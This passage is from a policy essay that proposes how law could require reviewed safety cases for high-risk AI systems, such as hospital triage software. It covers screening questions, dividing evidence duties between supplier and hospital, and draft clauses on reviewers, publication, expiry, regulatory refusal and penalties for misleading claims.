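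A presumption also suits a standard better than a safety case. Companies, authorities and critics can all examine a standard, although SCSC's February 2026 newsletter reports complaints about the transparency of the EU's process and access to the standards. A safety case is written for one system, so the presumption would rest on one reviewer's judgement. If legislators do attach a presumption to safety cases, it should at least lapse as soon as serious contrary evidence appears.

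The designs would treat the same organisations very differently:

| System | Safety case in every assessment | Screening | Presumption of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software | Required | Required, because an error can kill | Only if the supplier or hospital wants the legal protection |
| School timetable software | Required | Not required, after a one-page screen | Probably none |
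| Hiring software whose vendor suspects bias | Required, but a busy reviewer may miss the bias | Required, because an error can cost someone a job | Almost certainly none |

Screening is the best of the three if organisations can't easily argue that they're exempt. The law could require them to answer two questions. Could a wrong output lead to death, serious injury, detention, or the loss of a home, an income or legal status? Could the system wrong many people, in a way that is hard to reverse, before anyone noticed? A "yes" to either would trigger the duty.

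Organisations should answer as if every safeguard had failed. Otherwise they could escape the duty by listing untested safeguards, much as Canadian departments can lower their impact score. Suppose the hospital buys software that drafts letters to patients' family doctors. A wrong drug dose in a letter can kill, so the answer to the first question is "yes", even though managers may regard the drafting as office work and point out that a doctor reads every letter. The claim that doctors catch such errors belongs in the safety case.

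Organisations will still misclassify some systems, by mistake or deliberately. The law should therefore require them to publish their answers and let the regulator demand a safety case for any system it thinks they have misclassified. The regulator could also publish lists of uses that always need a safety case and uses that never do. The human rights committee's examples of low-risk uses, such as planning social events and shopping, would be easy to include in the second list.

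### Who would prove what at the hospital

The triage software fails the screen on the first question, so it needs a safety case. The law could divide the work between the supplier and the hospital like this:

| Subject | The supplier shows | The hospital shows |
|---|---|---|
| The software's errors | Error rates overall and for each group, measured at several hospitals | That the rates hold for a sample of its own past patients |
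| Nurses' corrections | What share of errors nurses must correct for the argument to hold | That its nurses correct at least that share, in every group |
| Waiting times | How many patients the software puts in the top level | That critical patients still see a doctor in time |
| Breakdowns | That an alarm sounds within a minute | That nurses then start ranking by hand within four minutes |
| Blind spots shared by software and nurses | Whose decisions the software learned from | The results of running it silently beside the nurses |
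| Updates | Notice of each change and of the claims it affects | A new check of those claims before patients depend on the update |

The hospital should be responsible for the top claim because it decides whether to let the software order the queue. But the supplier should have to do more than write "a nurse must check every level". If the supplier's argument depends on nurses correcting half of the errors, it should have to state that figure, so that a hospital whose nurses correct a quarter knows not to use the software. This would address the committee's complaint about developers passing on responsibility. The same rule should apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which would have to tell the supplier about changes that could affect the supplier's tests.

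Dividing the work also answers much of the objection about cost. Suppose the supplier's part costs £200,000, each hospital's part costs £15,000, and 100 hospits buy the software. If the supplier does its part once and divides the cost equally among the hospitals through its prices, each hospital pays £17,000. If every hospital had to produce the whole safety case, each would pay £215,000.

A small clinic that sees 40 critical patients a year can't measure an error rate of a few percent. The regulator could let similar clinics pool their results, provided each one checks that its staff use the software the same way the other clinics do. Exempting small deployers completely would be harder to defend, because a patient whom the software ranks too low is in the same danger at a small clinic as at a large hospital.

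### Draft provisions

The following clauses are a sketch in plain words, using the screening design. The periods and page limit are starting points for debate.

#### The criterion

The regulator publishes the greatest risk it will accept for each use that needs a safety case, stating which harm and which people the limit covers, and over what period. It also sets a limit for each affected group. Until the regulator has set these limits, the deployer's governing body sets them before testing begins, and the regulator may tighten them.

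Without this clause, an organisation with bad results could pass by choosing a lenient limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The clause follows that principle without making hospitals wait years for the regulator to work through its list.

Some harms don't fit this format, as human rights advocates may point out. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on "widespread discrimination" means little because nobody could test it. But many claims about rights are simply true or false and don't need a probability. The hospital could claim that any patient can have a doctor reconsider their place in the queue within 15 minutes, and an inspector could check this by requesting a review.

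Other objections are to the use itself. An employer might show that its software reads workers' emotions with 95% accuracy, but that would be irrelevant to anyone who thinks no employer should do this at all. Rijo reports that the human rights committee wants to ban the use of AI to infer emotions. Parliament should settle such questions first, and a safety case should never override a ban. The law should also keep the rest of the impact assessment, including any consultation with affected people, because they may raise harms missing from the hazard log.

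#### The contents

> The safety case describes the system, the setting and the hazards. It gives each claim and its evidence, explains why the evidence is enough, and lists every open doubt. The main argument fits in 30 pages. A named person with authority to stop the system signs to accept the remaining risk.

The words "why the evidence is enough" add the requirement that existing assessment laws most often lack. The page limit applies only to the argument, and the test data can go in annexes.

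The clause does not prescribe any tests because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, fixed rules give developers no reason to improve on them. This makes decisions less consistent, and two hospitals with the same software might get different ones. The regulator can limit this by publishing guidance, templates and its reasons for past decisions. Templates would also reduce the cost of writing a safety case.

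#### Evidence and access

> Anyone who relies on a test must keep the test materials, raw results, software version and settings until five years after the system's last use. The regulator and the reviewer may inspect them and repeat the tests. No contract may stop a supplier from giving a deployer the evidence needed for the deployer's safety case.

A reviewer can't check a result if the supplier has deleted the model that produced it. The reviewer also needs a right of access, because voluntary cooperation can end when the company and the reviewer disagree. *Guardrails for growth* makes this point about the AI Security Institute, which has no guarantee of seeing a new model before its release. Where the records contain patients' data, the hospital should replace names with codes and restrict who can see the records.

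Suppliers will object that this exposes their trade secrets, but a reviewer can run tests on the supplier's own computers, under a duty of confidentiality, without taking away the model or its code. The hospital needs only the error rates, the conditions in which the supplier measured them and the known weaknesses. It should not buy from a supplier that considers its error rate a trade secret.

#### The reviewer

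The regulator chooses the reviewer and pays for the review from a fixed fee the applicant paid in advance. The reviewer must not have worked for the applicant in the past three years and must not do so for two years after the review. The regulator and the applicant receive the verdict at the same time.

The clause keeps the reviewer's current and future income from depending on the verdict. For a hospital's safety case, the ban on other work should also cover work for the supplier.

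Even with screening, there may not be enough reviewers. A government could start with a few uses, such as triage and benefit decisions, and add others as it trains more people. One review of the supplier's part of a safety case could also serve every hospital that uses the system. If there are still too few reviewers, the government should cover fewer uses rather than shorten the reviews.

Industry capture is harder to prevent. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that large AI companies would capture their regulators, the Society for Computers and Law reported. Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether safety cases increase or reduce this risk. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence one set of written rules than many separate reviews of safety cases. But a reviewer's judgement leaves room for favours, and a regulator that never writes detailed rules may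 come to depend on companies for expertise.

As a precaution, a second team from another institution could review a random sample of approvals. If a fifth of all approvals were unjustified, a sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one unjustified approval. This works only if the second team does not share the first team's loyalties, so universities or a foreign regulator might be good choices.

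#### Publication

> Before using the system, the deployer publishes the argument, the criterion, the main results, the unresolved doubts and the reviewer's verdict. It may remove only details that would identify a person, help someone defeat a safeguard, or reveal a trade secret that is not a safety result. The reviewer states whether the removed passages affect the conclusion.

Outsiders may know about hazards that the author and the reviewer both missed. Publication also lets them judge the regulator, which is otherwise harder under a safety case regime than under fixed rules. The hospital could leave out of the published version the exact symptoms that move a patient up the queue, since some patients would exaggerate them, but it would have to include the higher error rate for people who need an interpreter, even if it was embarrassing. A public registry, like the one the UN human rights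 office recommends for governments' systems, would let another hospital find these results before buying the same software.

#### Expiry

> The safety case expires after 12 months. It expires sooner if someone changes the system or its use beyond the limits stated in the safety case, or if monitoring shows that a claim is no longer true. The deployer then returns to the last approved arrangement until the regulator accepts a revised safety case.

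A fixed renewal date catches slow changes that nobody reports, such as an ageing population. At renewal, the hospital needs new evidence only for the claims that a change has affected. It must also keep enough trained staff to rank patients by hand, or returning to the old arrangement will be impossible in practice.

#### The power to refuse

> Nobody may use a system that needs a safety case until the regulator has accepted the safety case. The regulator must decide within 90 days and give reasons. It may refuse, set conditions, or later suspend its acceptance. A missed deadline does not count as acceptance. The applicant may appeal.

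This clause puts the burden of proof on the applicant. That would be a large change in Britain, where, according to Computer Weekly, the communications and data protection regulators can neither refuse a new AI product nor approve it in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines, which are also useful, profitable and dangerous, and have a specific regulator in every developed country.

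Refusing or delaying approval can also harm patients. The hospital now ranks 120 critical patients a year too low. If the software and the nurses' checks together reduced this to the board's limit of 90, a 90-day delay would leave about seven more patients ranked too low. But if the software and the nurses miss the same cases, the number could rise to 135 a year, and 90 days of use would add about four. The regulator can reduce both dangers by accepting a limited trial first, such as the silent run, which puts no patient at risk.

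The law should let applicants take a late regulator to court for a decision, and the time the regulator takes over each application should be published. This is better than treating silence as acceptance, which would keep a slow regulator from holding up a good product but would also lead the least prepared regulator to approve the most systems without reading their safety cases.

Systems already in use need a transition period, since switching them all off on the day the law begins could do more harm than leaving them on. The regulator could set a deadline for each kind of system, with the earliest deadlines for the most dangerous. A permanent exemption would give organisations a reason to keep old software that nobody has checked.

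#### Penalties for misleading claims

> It is an offence to make a safety claim knowing that it is misleading, or without caring whether it is. It is also an offence to withhold important evidence against a claim. Fines for companies rise with turnover. Nobody may punish an employee for reporting such conduct to the regulator or the reviewer.

The regulator will never repeat every test, so it has to rely on much of what the applicant writes. Fines for misleading statements should rise with turnover, because a fixed sum that deters a small supplier may not deter a large one. A fine is a poor penalty for a public hospital, because the money comes out of patient care. Suspending the software, or disciplining the executive who signed the misleading statement, would be fairer to patients.

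The offence should not cover honest mistakes that the author corrects promptly. If authors could go to prison for every wrong estimate, their lawyers would replace "nurses correct at least half of the errors" with "nurses provide appropriate oversight", which nobody could prove false. For the same reason, listing a doubt should not count as an admission of negligence. But a court should be able to consider whether the hospital acted on the doubts it listed.
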